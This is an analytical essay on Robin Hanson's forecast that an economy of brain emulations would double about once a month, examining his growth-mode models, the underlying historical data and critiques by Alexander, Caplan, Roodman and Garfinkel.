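# Robin Hanson's forecast that an economy of brain emulations would double every month

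## What did Hanson forecast, and on what conditions?

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, uses standard physics, economics and psychology to work out what kind of society would form around one imagined technology, the brain emulation. The book's best-known estimate is that an economy run by brain emulations would double in size about once a month.

### Ems, copies and speeds

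An em, Hanson's short word for a brain emulation, is software that reproduces the signal processing of one particular human brain. To make one, engineers would scan the brain finely enough to record its cells' features and connections, then build a computer model that processes signals in the same way. A good enough model would respond to the world much as the scanned person would. Hanson writes in the book's *Introduction* that one could talk with it and persuade it to do useful jobs. The engineers would need to know how each kind of cell behaves and copy the brain accurately, but they would not need to understand how a brain produces thought.

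Because an em is software, anyone with its file and spare hardware can copy it, along with its memories and skills. The original and the copy then become less alike as they have different experiences. An employer could train one em for a job and run a million copies of it.

An em can also run faster or slower than a human brain, depending on how much hardware its owner pays for. Hanson expects brain models to split well across many parallel processors, so the cost of running an em would be roughly proportional to its speed, from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. He takes 1,000 times human speed as typical and calls an em at that speed a kilo-em. A kilo-em costs about 1,000 times as much per hour as a human-speed em but does 1,000 hours of thinking in that time, so an hour of thought costs about the same at either speed. Hanson therefore does not expect speed itself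 to add much to growth. Most of the growth would come from making more ems, which factories could produce as fast as they produce machines.

Because ems run at different speeds, Hanson distinguishes objective time, which is calendar time, from subjective time, which is time as an em experiences it. A kilo-em experiences 1,000 subjective years in one objective year.

### The wording of the forecast

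An economy's doubling time is how long it takes to double its output at its current growth rate. For the world economy, output means world product, the total value of the goods and services produced in a year. Hanson puts the present doubling time at 15 years, which corresponds to growth of about 4.7% a year. That is somewhat fast (at 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years), but the difference hardly matters when the forecast is a doubling time of one month.

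Hanson's doubling time of one month is a working figure chosen from a wide range. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, quotes a passage in *Book Review: Age of Em* (2016) where Hanson says that, with further innovation, the em economy might double "every objective year, month, week, or day". The economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks the forecast absurd, quotes Hanson's choice for the rest of the book, "an economic doubling time of 1 month", in a review for Econlib (2016). The summary at the front of the book gives the figure as "roughly every month or so, or even faster", and the book's website gives it as every few weeks. Hanson says that he sets such figures either at the most likely value or at a simple one that makes further analysis easier.

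Hanson gets the range from past jumps in economic growth and from the time factories need to reproduce their own contents. He calls the predictions he draws from past growth "clearly fantastic" and acknowledges that they rest on a few data points.

In the *Introduction*, Hanson suggests that the world economy might move from present growth rates to the new one within roughly five years. *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015), an article from the year before the book, gives just under a decade. The em era proper would then last one or two objective years. After that, Hanson says in MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, something else may happen, "I know not what".

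Here is what monthly doubling amounts to if it holds steady:

| Objective time | Doublings | Output compared with the start | Time for the same growth at today's rate | Time as a kilo-em experiences it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 2 times | 15 years | about 83 years |
| 1 year | 12 | 4,096 times | 180 years | 1,000 years |
| 2 years | 24 | about 16.8 million times | 360 years | 2,000 years |

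An economy that doubled every month would grow by about 2.3% a day, matching a year of growth at today's rate every two days.

The faster the economy doubles, the shorter the era must be. An economy that doubled daily for a year would grow to more than 10<sup>109</sup> times its original size, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The fast end of Hanson's range therefore requires an era of weeks, and the "year or two" applies to monthly doubling.

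The last column of the table holds a result that surprises many readers. If output doubles once in 83 subjective years, a kilo-em sees growth of about 0.8% per subjective year, less than a fifth of what people see now. The break-even speed is 180 times human: any em faster than that lives in an economy that seems to grow more slowly than ours. This is why Hanson can describe the em world as more stable than the present one while also predicting the fastest growth in history. (He says the era may feel like "several millennia" to typical ems. On his own central figures it would be one or two.)

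### What the month does in the rest of the book

Much of the book's detail depends on this growth rate. If the economy doubles every month, the stock of buildings and equipment has to grow at roughly the same pace, so Hanson describes ems building their cities from modular units that can be assembled quickly. These units would not last as long as our buildings, because durability is worth less when a better design will be available in a few weeks.

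Long-distance trade shrinks for a related reason. A cargo that spends a month at sea ties up money that could have doubled elsewhere, so the goods would have to sell for about twice their cost to break even. Production therefore becomes very local. Travel also becomes less practical because ems run so fast. Alexander calculates that a one-hour flight from New York to Los Angeles would feel like about 40 days to a kilo-em.

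The monthly doubling time is part of Hanson's reason for expecting a typical em to be a kilo-em, which runs at a thousand times human speed. He expects a working life to last about a subjective century. The economy would double several times during the career of an em much slower than a kilo-em, so its job would change before its career was over. Ems much faster than kilo-ems would notice signal delays when they met colleagues across a large city in virtual reality. If the economy doubled every year instead, jobs would change much less during a career, and slower ems would be fast enough.

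Ordinary humans, meanwhile, would lose their jobs but gain on their investments. Hanson says that humans would get richer fast, by which he means humans collectively. Someone who owned $10,000 of the em economy and kept the same share as it grew would have about $41 million after twelve doublings. Someone with no savings, property or claim on anyone else's would get nothing from this growth, because wages for human work would have largely disappeared.

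### The conditions

Hanson's forecast describes what would happen if cheap brain emulations ("ems") arrived. Alexander quotes Hanson as expecting his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% without assuming them.

The forecast depends heavily on brain emulations, or ems, being cheap. Firms have no reason to employ an em that costs more to run than a human costs to hire, so an em that needed a billion-dollar machine would have almost no effect on world product, even if it were a great scientific achievement. Once an em costs less than a human, firms can keep adding copies until wages fall close to the cost of the hardware. The supply of labour can then grow as fast as anyone can build computers.

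Hanson also usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. A government that capped the number of copies, or took a year to approve each building, would end monthly doubling in its territory. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could limit copying, though he thinks it would require a level of surveillance that is hard to achieve. When Caplan objected that real economies are full of such bottlenecks, Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that his book is mainly about what happens once people have overcome them. This is a legitimate way to set up a scenario, but it narrows the forecast to an economy that has already removed the obstacles to very fast growth.

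Hanson's remaining condition is that AI built by the usual methods will be less than halfway to human-level ability when ems arrive. Otherwise there would be little demand for em workers, since ordinary software could do their jobs.

His post *Researcher Returns Diminish* shows how the length of the age of em depends on how far AI has advanced when ems arrive. Suppose AI would need three centuries at past rates to reach human level. With the economy doubling every 15 years, that is 20 doublings. Hanson assumes that AI progress tracks economic growth rather than calendar time, so if ems arrive at the halfway point, ten doublings remain, which would take ten months in an economy that doubles monthly. He then argues that the true figure could be nearer twenty months, because perhaps half of em growth would come from making more ems and would bring no new ideas. If AI is already nine-tenths of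 the way there when ems arrive, two doublings remain, and the age of em ends in two to four months.

Some critics think it would be even shorter, since a million brilliant em researchers, each running at a million times human speed, could solve the AI problem almost at once. Hanson answers that running them would cost as much as running a trillion ems at human speed, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could pay for them. He adds that research output seems to rise more like the square root of the number of researchers than in proportion to it.

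### Would ems come first?

Hanson's "less than halfway" estimate comes from asking AI experts he met how far their own subfield had come toward human-level ability in the past twenty years. Typical answers were 5 to 10%. At that rate, getting all the way to human level would take 200 to 400 years, whereas he guessed that ems would need about a century.

Alexander objects to Hanson's treatment of both AI and ems. In published surveys, hundreds of AI researchers generally expected human-level AI in less than 50 years, but Hanson set these surveys aside in favour of informal conversations. He was not similarly sceptical about ems. As far as Alexander can tell, Hanson consulted no neuroscientists and relied on a few enthusiastic futurists. Alexander also doubts that AI progress will continue at the rate of the last twenty years, because a richer world with better tools and more money for AI should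 progress faster. Hanson argues in the book that extra research funding produces much less than proportionate progress, but Alexander looked up the study Hanson cites and found that it concerned government funding and crop yields.

More generally, the review argues that engineers have mostly built machines that do a job before anyone understood how living things do it. Cars do not have muscles, and the Wright brothers' first aeroplane did not flap its wings. In 2016 researchers were still struggling to simulate a nematode worm, which has a few hundred neurons.

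Hanson did little to dispute this. In *Alexander on Age of Em* he calls the likelihood of the scenario an auxiliary topic on which he claims less expertise, and says that his real subject is what would happen if cheap ems were the next huge social change. That seems a fair account of the book, but it doesn't answer Alexander's objection.

Ten years on, the order of arrival looks worse for Hanson. By late 2026, AI systems not built from brain scans write a large share of new software and do original mathematics. Brain emulation has also advanced, but from much further back. Zanichelli, Schons, Freeman and colleagues (2025) report in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that nobody has yet recorded the activity of any animal's whole brain at the resolution of single neurons. They think faithful emulation of brains with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, may be possible within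 the decade for a few hundred million dollars. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's. MxSchons' *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost of mapping a brain's wiring falling from about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 toward $1 by 2030. Even at $1, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons of one human brain would cost $86 billion, and emulation requires more than a map. The Allen Institute, in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, puts human emulation "likely a few decades away". The halfway condition will probably fail unless AI stalls for a long time or speeds up work on emulation far more than work on AI itself.

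### The 2023 restatement

Hanson has since restated the forecast without the condition. In *AI Risk, Again* (2023), a post he wrote after ChatGPT alarmed many people, he says that if past trends continue, the world economy will likely enter a transition sometime in the next few centuries. The transition would last roughly a decade, after which the economy might double "every few months or faster". Another jump in the growth rate might plausibly follow within a year or two.

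Hanson names an economy dominated by artificial intelligence as the most likely cause. He mentions brain emulations only in parentheses, as one form this AI might take, alongside "more alien forms".

Compared with the book, the later forecast moves the date from about a century away to a few centuries away and makes the central growth rate a little slower. Even that small change has a large effect, because output that doubles every three months instead of every month grows 256-fold in two years instead of 16.8 million-fold. Both rates are still far outside anything economists have measured. Because the later forecast no longer requires ems, it also depends much more on the condition "if past trends continue".

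## How does economic history yield a month, and an era of a year or two?

The growth rate in the forecast is older than the book. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson fitted curves to two million years of world product and worked out what would follow if the pattern repeated. The paper makes no use of brain emulations. It treats history as a sequence of what Hanson calls growth modes, long periods in which the economy grows at a roughly constant exponential rate, with a comparatively short transition from each mode to a faster one. Hanson finds three modes so far (hunting, farming and industry) and asks how fast a fourth would be.

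### Two million years in 54 points

Most of the 54 points in the data series come from the economic historian Brad De Long, and most are indirect estimates of output. Economists have direct estimates of world product only for the last century or two. For earlier dates, *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (De Long, 1998) multiplies estimates of population by estimates of income per head. De Long calls these income estimates "largely-Malthusian" in Equitable Growth's 2014 reprint of the paper. In a Malthusian economy, people raise more children whenever there is food to spare, so income per head stays near subsistence and output grows only about as fast as the population. The early output figures are therefore nearly population figures, and Hanson expresses the whole series in units of one person living at subsistence.

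Hanson replaced De Long's figures for the time before 10,000 BC, which rested on a single source from 1960, with two newer estimates: about 10,000 people at two million BC and about half a million at 750,000 BC. Calculating the hunters' growth rate from such numbers doesn't require fitting a curve. Growing from 10,000 people to the roughly four million alive when farming began takes 8.6 doublings, which over two million years is one doubling about every 230,000 years. Whether growth was steady in between is much less certain. The geneticists and anthropologists behind the estimate for two million BC wrote only that they "cannot reject exponential growth" over the period, which is a much weaker claim than that growth was exponential.

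De Long thought the choice of population source hardly mattered for later dates, because nearly all the sources agree. The exception he names is an estimate for around 5000 BC that is eight times the others. In Hanson's models, farming overtakes hunting at about that time. A factor of eight is three doublings, and the whole farming era had only seven or eight doublings.

### Two ways to combine the modes

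Hanson's simpler model treats each mode as an exponential curve with its own doubling time and adds the curves together. A slow mode with a long head start makes up nearly all of the total until a faster one overtakes it, and the total then grows at the faster rate. Four such curves fit the data with an average error of 1.8%.

One of the four curves doubles every 58 years and is the largest from 1730 to 1903, but Hanson could not match it to any natural period of history. He thinks the fit needed this extra curve because the industrial revolution was more gradual than a plain sum of curves allows.

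To allow for gradual transitions, he replaced the sum with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

C(x, y, a) = (x<sup>a</sup> + y<sup>a</sup>)<sup>1/a</sup>

Here x is the output of the old mode, y is the output of the new one, and a sets how abrupt the transition is. When a is 1, the formula is an ordinary sum. When a is very large, the total nearly equals the larger of x and y, so growth switches to the new rate almost as soon as y exceeds x. When a is close to 0, the new mode speeds up growth long before y reaches x, and the old mode slows growth long afterwards.

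The combined economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the new mode's weight is y<sup>a</sup>/(x<sup>a</sup> + y<sup>a</sup>). When the new mode is a tenth the size of the old one, its weight is 0.4% if a is 2.4, which is too little to notice, but 45% if a is 0.094.

Hanson's fit gives those two values for the arrival of farming and of industry. He suggests that farming came abruptly because it competed with hunting for land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for industry and industrial techniques improved farming.

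| Mode | Doubling time, sum model | Largest from | Doubling time, CES model | Largest from | CES value of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | – |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 | 0.094 |

The models have the same number of free parameters. Hanson prefers the CES model, which fits only slightly better, with an average error of 1.7%. But choosing it lowers the estimate of industry's doubling time from 15 years to 6.3, and every forecast starts from that estimate.

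The 6.3-year doubling time that Hanson extrapolates from is itself a forecast. The world economy has never doubled that fast, which would take growth of 11.6% a year. In the CES model, growth approaches this rate as the transition from farming to industry completes. With the parameter a as low as 0.094, that transition takes about four centuries. The growth rate gets a tenth of the way from farming's rate to industry's in about 1806, and nine-tenths of the way in about 2234. The 15-year doubling time that economists observe falls partway through the transition.

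Hanson recognised that it is also historically odd for an industrial era to begin "officially" in 2020. He suggested that the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists might distinguish the new mode. As a weak hint of this, he noted that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double, and that the number of American engineers has doubled every ten years.

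### From past speed-ups to the next one

To get a forecast, Hanson assumes that the next speed-up will resemble the earlier ones, and he treats each earlier one as a sample. Human history supplies very few, so he adds another by taking the growth of animal brains as the mode before hunting. From fossil evidence he estimates that the largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years over the last 550 million. He then divides industry's doubling time by each past speed-up:

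| Past speed-up | Factor, CES model | Next doubling time | Factor, sum model | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain growth to hunting | 152 | 2.1 weeks | 148 | 0.1 years |
| Hunting to farming | 246 | 1.3 weeks | 267 | 0.05 years |
| Farming to industry | 144 | 2.3 weeks | – | – |
| Farming to the 58-year curve | – | – | 15 | 1 year |
| The 58-year curve to industry | – | – | 4 | 4 years |

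Hanson calls the CES result "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". But the precision comes from just three ratios that lie close together, and one of them compares economic growth with growth in the size of animals' brains, which Hanson concedes is not obviously growth in world product. The sum model fits the same data almost as well and gives doubling times from about 18 days to four years.

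Hanson's range changed as he changed models. When he announced the first draft of his paper in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a mailing-list post, he put the next doubling time between one month and four years, which is close to what the sum model gives. In the abstract of the final version, he described it as "measured in days, not years".

Ten years later Hanson presented the argument to engineers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, using rounder numbers. The farming economy doubled every 900 years, about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy doubles every 15 years, about 60 times as fast as farming. If the next speed-up is also between 60-fold and 250-fold, he wrote, the economy's doubling time would be between a week and a month.

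That range of roughly a week to a month requires the 6.3-year doubling time, which gives 9 to 38 days when divided by 250 and 60. Dividing 15 years by the same factors gives about three weeks to three months. But the factor of 60 came from comparing farming with a 15-year doubling time, so it no longer applies if industry doubles every 6.3 years. Industry would then grow 144 times as fast as farming, and the consistent range is 9 to 16 days.

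Hanson had avoided this mix-up in a 2004 essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which the programmer Hal Finney (2004) forwarded to a futurist mailing list. There he applies speed-ups of 150 to 300 to a "real" industrial doubling time of about six years and gets a new doubling time of seven to sixteen days. The 300 comes from comparing the growth of animal brains with the expansion of the universe, which Hanson counts as the slowest growth mode. Without that comparison, the shortest doubling time would be about nine days.

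Both versions of the arithmetic seem to appear in the book. The growth chapter, in a passage that Caplan quotes in his Econlib review, gives one week to one month. The chapter on past eras in *The Age of Em* gives "every few weeks or months", which is what 15 years yields. Hanson's working figure of a month still fits after the correction, since it is 15 years divided by 180, and 180 lies between 60 and 250. But it is now closer to the fast end of the range, which runs from three weeks to three months and has a geometric midpoint of about six weeks. A doubling time of one week is supported only if one accepts the 6.3-year figure.

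The speed of the change also comes from the CES model. Hanson assumes that the next transition would follow a curve as gradual in shape as the industrial one, with the same low value of a. In the 2004 essay, he imagines world growth of 6% in 2040, 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046. The transition takes about five years, while the industrial one took centuries, because the new mode's doubling time is so short.

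Finney thought this seemed inconsistent with another essay, in which Hanson had concluded that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as widely useful as the computer. He asked how Hanson would reconcile the two. In the 2004 essay, Hanson accepted that a doubling time of a week or two is hard to take seriously without an explanation of how it could happen. The historical pattern gives a growth rate but doesn't explain what would cause it, so Hanson looked for a cause in machines that could replace human labour.

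### Why the era would be so short

Hanson estimates the length of the em era from how many times the economy doubled in each earlier era. In the CES model, world product doubled 8.9 times under hunting, 7.6 times under farming, and more than 9.2 times under industry by 2000. The book rounds these counts to between seven and ten doublings per era. The era of brain growth had about 16 doublings. If the em economy doubles once a month, seven to ten doublings would take seven to ten months, and 16 would take a year and four months.

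"A year or two" is therefore a generous rounding. At one doubling a month, two years would include 24 doublings, more than any earlier mode had. The era's length depends much more on the doubling time than on the number of doublings. Seven doublings at three weeks each take five months, while ten at three months each take two and a half years.

Hanson thinks each growth mode lasts until the economy reaches the size, density or level of technology that makes a new way of growing possible. In the book he connects this with how innovations spread. Primates may have needed large enough brains before they could pass on tools by culture instead of by genes. Foragers may have needed a dense and reliable food supply before they could settle, and farmers may have needed a fine enough division of labour before specialists could spread ideas by talking to one another. If the next threshold is also about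 ten doublings away, an economy that doubles monthly would reach it in about ten months.

The rule has already failed to predict the end of the industrial era. By the CES model's count, if industry had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next transition would have come in 1996 or 1976. In *Economics Of The Singularity* Hanson wrote that we "seem already overdue". Comparing industry with brain growth moves the date to about 2075. In the 1998 paper he also tried counting doublings only from when a mode becomes the largest, which gives 2067 or 2075 from the human eras and 2120 from brain growth. A few extra doublings lengthen the industrial era by decades but would lengthen an em era by only a few months, so the forecast of a short em era is more reliable than the rule behind it.

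On the book's website, Hanson derives the year or two from a different pattern, that each era has had a similar total number of humans. The book estimates that about 20 billion people have been born since 1750, that 50 to 100 billion were born during the farming era, and that about as many near-humans were born in the million or so years before farming. These totals are only loosely similar, since the farming era may have had five times as many people as the industrial era has had so far.

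Head counts also work badly for ems, because it is unclear what to count. Most ems at any one time are what Hanson calls spurs, copies that do a few hours' work and then end or retire. A subjective day lasts 86 seconds for a kilo-em. If a billion kilo-ems each made one spur per subjective day, they would make a trillion in one objective day, several times the number of humans who have ever lived. A count of only the people whose brains supplied the copies might never pass a few thousand. Doublings of output don't have this problem and are the better basis for the estimate.

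### What might end it

The extrapolation suggests that the em era would end with another jump in growth, and the book mentions a following era in which the economy doubles in hours. The em era could also end as in Hanson's calculation about AI research, where ordinary AI reaches human level after about ten more doublings and ems lose their jobs to it. Or growth might stop. In the 1998 paper, Hanson thought it very likely that the economy would reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades at most, even if the next mode doubled as slowly as every two years.

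He has also looked to past eras for clues about what might follow the em era, as he did for the growth rate. In *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he notes that paired advances in calculating and communicating came around the middle of each past era: reasoning and language for foragers, mathematics and writing for farmers, computers and electronic communication for industry. None of these changed the growth rate at the time, but he finds it hard to imagine the era that followed each pair without them. For ems, he suggests a better language for expressing and manipulating brain states, or markets that pool beliefs about many connected questions. He calls these ideas crude speculation from three data points.

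The Overcoming Bias post *The Great Cycle Rule* reports a similar pattern. Ice ages, the rise and fall of empires, and business cycles each lasted between a quarter and a third of their era's doubling time, so an em economy might have a main cycle of about a week. Hanson says he has no idea why the pattern holds. With only three eras and a free choice of what to compare, some patterns will turn up by chance, and the pattern in the number of doublings per era could also be a coincidence.

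In a talk about the book, Hanson says his audience should worry more about not knowing what follows the era than about how ems would treat humans during it.

Caplan thinks the era is long enough to worry about. Hanson hopes ems would leave humans alone as a kind of retired class, because both would depend on the same legal and financial institutions. Caplan replies that ems would experience millennia in one human year. If each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year is around 40%.

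The compounding is right, but it requires about 100 generations in an objective year, which makes each generation of kilo-ems only ten subjective years long. If a generation lasts 25 subjective years, an objective year contains 40 generations, and the risk is 18% over one objective year and 33% over two. If a generation means a century-long career, the risks are about 5% and 10%. The 0.5% risk per generation is Caplan's illustration, with no evidence behind it.

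Hanson's answer in *Caplan on Age of Em* is that Caplan takes him to be offering more reassurance than he can. He had called peaceful retirement "a reasonable hope", which is different from telling people not to worry, and he can say little about what happens after the year or two is over. Caplan was not satisfied. In a second Econlib post (2016), he wrote that his argument implies humans are likely to be wiped out one year into the era, and asked Hanson to say what was wrong with it. (At 40% a year, the risk passes even odds after about 16 months.)

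Hanson could have challenged the assumption that every generation brings a new and equal risk. If shared institutions protect humans, the danger depends on whether those institutions last, and a thousand peaceful subjective years might add little to it. But he gives no reason to think they would last that long, and a society that goes through ten or more working lifetimes in a year has many chances to change how it treats its human retirees. Caplan does not expect the massacre either. He thinks employers would copy only the most docile people, and such ems would pose no serious threat.

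## Does economic growth really move in separate modes?

Hanson's method uses each past jump in the growth rate as a sample of the next one, so it works only if history consists of separate modes. But the same figures also look roughly like one long acceleration, in which growth sped up gradually as the world economy got larger, with no separate jumps to sample.

### The tests in Hanson's paper

Hanson compared his models with a hyperbola, the simplest curve of continuous acceleration. The best-fitting hyperbola reaches infinite output in 2004 and misses the data by 10% on average, compared with 1.8% for his sum of exponential curves. The sum has an advantage in this comparison because a formula with more adjustable numbers can nearly always get closer to the data. Four exponential curves have eight adjustable numbers, a starting size and a growth rate for each, while a simple hyperbola has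 at most three.

Hanson also ran a fairer test by refitting both his models to the figures up to 1900 and using them to forecast the twentieth century. The sum model forecast 35-fold growth by 2000, compared with 37-fold in his data. The CES model, which he prefers, forecast only 22-fold growth, because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition at about 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's eventual doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years instead of 6.3. Hanson concluded that his estimates of timing are less reliable than his estimates of growth rates.

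Both models extended an acceleration that had begun well before 1900, whereas the em forecast concerns a mode that has not started, which is harder to predict. Hanson's numbers allow a rough test of this harder kind of forecast. Suppose a forecaster in 1700 had known today's estimates for brain growth, hunting and farming. Dividing farming's doubling time of 909 years by the two earlier speed-ups, 246 and 152, gives a next doubling time of four to six years. The fastest world growth since then, about 6% a year in the 1960s, doubles output in 12 years. The forecast would therefore have been two to three times too fast, but far better than expecting farming's growth rate to continue. The forecast date would have been far too late, since industry would take over around AD 3200 if farming lasted for as many doublings as hunting did.

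### Continuous acceleration

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy:

growth rate = s × Y<sup>B</sup>

Here Y is output, s is a constant, and B sets how strongly size affects growth. If B is 0, growth is exponential and the doubling time never changes. If B is above 0, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the total time for infinitely many doublings is finite, so the curve reaches infinity on a particular date. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted such a curve to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, which has now passed.

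Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, turns the idea into a statistical model by adding depreciation and a random shock at every moment to the formula for output growth. The shocks carry forward, so an early plague or invention affects all later output, and the model gives a probability distribution for output at each date. Roodman then finds the parameters that make the recorded history most probable. Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, he estimates B at 0.55 (standard error 0.05), so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. The median date for infinite output is 2047, and other choices of data move it between 2041 and 2060.

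Roodman does not expect infinite output, because energy and other physical limits would prevent it. In one of the paper's simulations, production uses up natural resources, and output shoots up and then collapses to zero. Roodman concludes that the world economy is probably less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

A hyperbolic economy would pass through monthly doubling without settling there. If shocks and depreciation are ignored, a curve with B at 0.55 reaches a one-month doubling time less than three months before it reaches infinity. Reaching monthly doubling from a 15-year doubling time would take about 39 years, with growth visibly speeding up throughout. Hanson expects the whole change to take about five years and the new rate then to hold for a year or two. The two readings therefore differ most in how much warning people would get.

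Roodman's results also contain some evidence for modes. The output figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 are progressively higher in the range the model predicts, and those since 1960 are progressively lower. When Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700, output as high as the 1820 figure had a probability of about 10%. Random shocks around a smooth acceleration do not fully account for the industrial revolution.

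### The argument over Garfinkel's essay

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, asks whether growth was speeding up before the industrial revolution. The essay tests economist Michael Kremer's 1993 claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the world economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. The alternative is that growth changed pace once, in the centuries around the industrial revolution. Garfinkel examined the standard population estimates and several archaeological datasets, including radiocarbon data, and found very little support for Kremer's claim. A regression on the population figures up to 1700 treats the growth rate as proportional to population raised to the power B, and puts B between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes exponential growth, where B is 0, but not Kremer's claim, where B is 1. However,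 the essay mainly concludes that too little is known to settle the question. Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC, for example, seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

Garfinkel leans towards a single change of pace for reasons that have little to do with the population figures. If population size drove growth, China should have industrialised first, since it had roughly 30 times as many people as Britain and similarly advanced technology. For much of its history South Korea has grown perhaps ten times as fast as North Korea, which must be because of institutions. And before coal, nearly all usable energy came from plants and the animals that ate them, which loosely limited output per person.

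These arguments support Hanson's claim that farming and industry were different modes, but they give much weaker support to the claim that the next mode will be faster by a similar factor. Garfinkel thinks two past jumps could justify odds above 50% on at least one more, but that economic history still gives less reason to expect a growth explosion than people had supposed.

In the comments under Garfinkel's essay, Roodman objects that the essay mostly tests whether B equals 1, although any B above 0 leads to infinity. Garfinkel accepted this. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that continuous acceleration should be the default because it needs fewer parameters, and that growth since 1500, the period with the best data, looks continuous. But a transition between modes would look much the same if it were spread over several centuries, and the one in Hanson's CES model lasts about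 four centuries.

Roodman's other complaint is that Hanson's paper, like most work on the subject, has no explicit statistical model. Any curve fits any data if the leftover errors can take whatever form they need to. To compare two curves properly, one has to say how the errors should behave, usually that each is independent of the last, and then check. Hanson reports that his main errors look like fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years. Errors with that pattern are not independent, so an average error of 1.8% does not show how probable the model is. (Roodman's own model has a milder version of this fault, in its run of high values followed by a run of low ones.)

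Roodman also points out that the sum model, taken literally, implies that every later revolution was already under way two million years ago. Extended back to 4700 BC, the industrial curve falls to about 10<sup>−132</sup> of its size in 1903, far less than one person's output. Hanson's idea that each mode can begin only after the economy reaches a threshold would avoid this problem, but the equations he fitted contain no thresholds, so they can't be used to predict when the economy will reach the next one.

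### What the early figures can support

Roodman weights his observations using a population database whose estimates have a stated uncertainty of 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. The average errors of Hanson's sum and his hyperbola are both well within those margins for most of history, so the early figures give little help in choosing between the two.

Hanson's two oldest population figures are even less reliable. His estimate of half a million people in 750,000 BC comes from a 1984 calculation by Kenneth Weiss, who multiplied inhabited area by population density. Roodman redid the multiplication and got 9.65 million, more than twice the number of people alive when farming began. Weiss readily assumed that his paper contained an error. Hanson's figure of 10,000 people in two million BC comes from genetics and describes the breeding population from which living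 humans descend. The total population may have been much larger.

Such mistakes have a fairly small effect on doubling times. If 100,000 people were alive at two million BC instead of 10,000, hunting's doubling time would rise from about 230,000 years to 376,000, and the shortest doubling time that the CES model forecasts would fall from about nine days to under six.

The modern figures include a large assumption too. De Long's preferred series, which Hanson uses, adds a quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods. Spread evenly over the two centuries, this adjustment doubles the rise in output during the twentieth century, so the 37-fold rise in Hanson's test would be about 18-fold without it. It also adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, which matters when comparing his models with official statistics.

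Even with better data, there would be very few transitions to study. Hanson assumes that each speed-up is a random draw from the same distribution, which means the next one is equally likely to have any rank in size among them. With three past speed-ups, the chance that the next one falls between the smallest and the largest is one half. With only the two from human history, it is one third. The close agreement between the CES model's three factors therefore gives much less assurance than it seems to.

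### An archaeological test

In the blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson looks for evidence in prehistory. Many archaeologists had described a revolution in human behaviour about 50,000 years ago, with a sudden burst of art and complex tools. That would be a problem for Hanson's model, which treats everything from the first humans to the first farmers as one mode. He writes that his model predicts growth accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago, nearly reaching the full farming rate about 5,000 years ago.

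He cites newer finds in support. According to one study of South African tools, hunters made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought. A 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan contained many objects typical of much later sites, which suggests that farming villages had very early origins.

This evidence counts against a revolution missing from Hanson's list of modes. It doesn't favour modes over continuous acceleration, which also predicts gradual change. Tools and settlements show what people could do, but they are little guide to how fast the population was growing.

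The prediction also conflicts with Hanson's paper. In the CES model, *a* is 2.4 for farming, so growth takes about 2,400 years to go from a tenth to nine-tenths of the way from the hunting rate to the farming rate. A change spread over tens of thousands of years would need a value close to industry's 0.094. If the archaeology does show such a slow acceleration, it supports the blog post's version of the model and undermines the fitted one.

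### Growth since the models were fitted

If the CES model is right, growth should by now have risen much of the way to 11.6% a year. The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The table compares the growth implied by each of Hanson's models with measured growth. Its last column extends De Long's allowance for better goods to the present.

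| | CES model | Sum model | Measured | Measured, with allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate, mid-1960s | 4.1% | 4.3% | about 6% | about 6.7% |
| Growth in output, 2000–2019 | 2.7-fold | 2.4-fold | 2-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Growth rate, 2026 | 5.9% | 4.7% | 3.1% | 3.8% |

In the CES model, growth rises by nearly half after the 1960s, but measured growth has fallen by about half. The sum model does better, as it did in the test from 1900, because its growth rate levels off near 4.7%. This is a problem for the forecast because the tight cluster of doubling times around two weeks comes from the CES model, while the sum model gives anything from 18 days to four years.

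The predicted dates for the next transition are a weaker test. The CES model gave 1976 and 1996, and the sum model gave 1963. No transition happened on those dates, but all three had already passed when Hanson published them. The sum model's next dates are 2032 and 2066.

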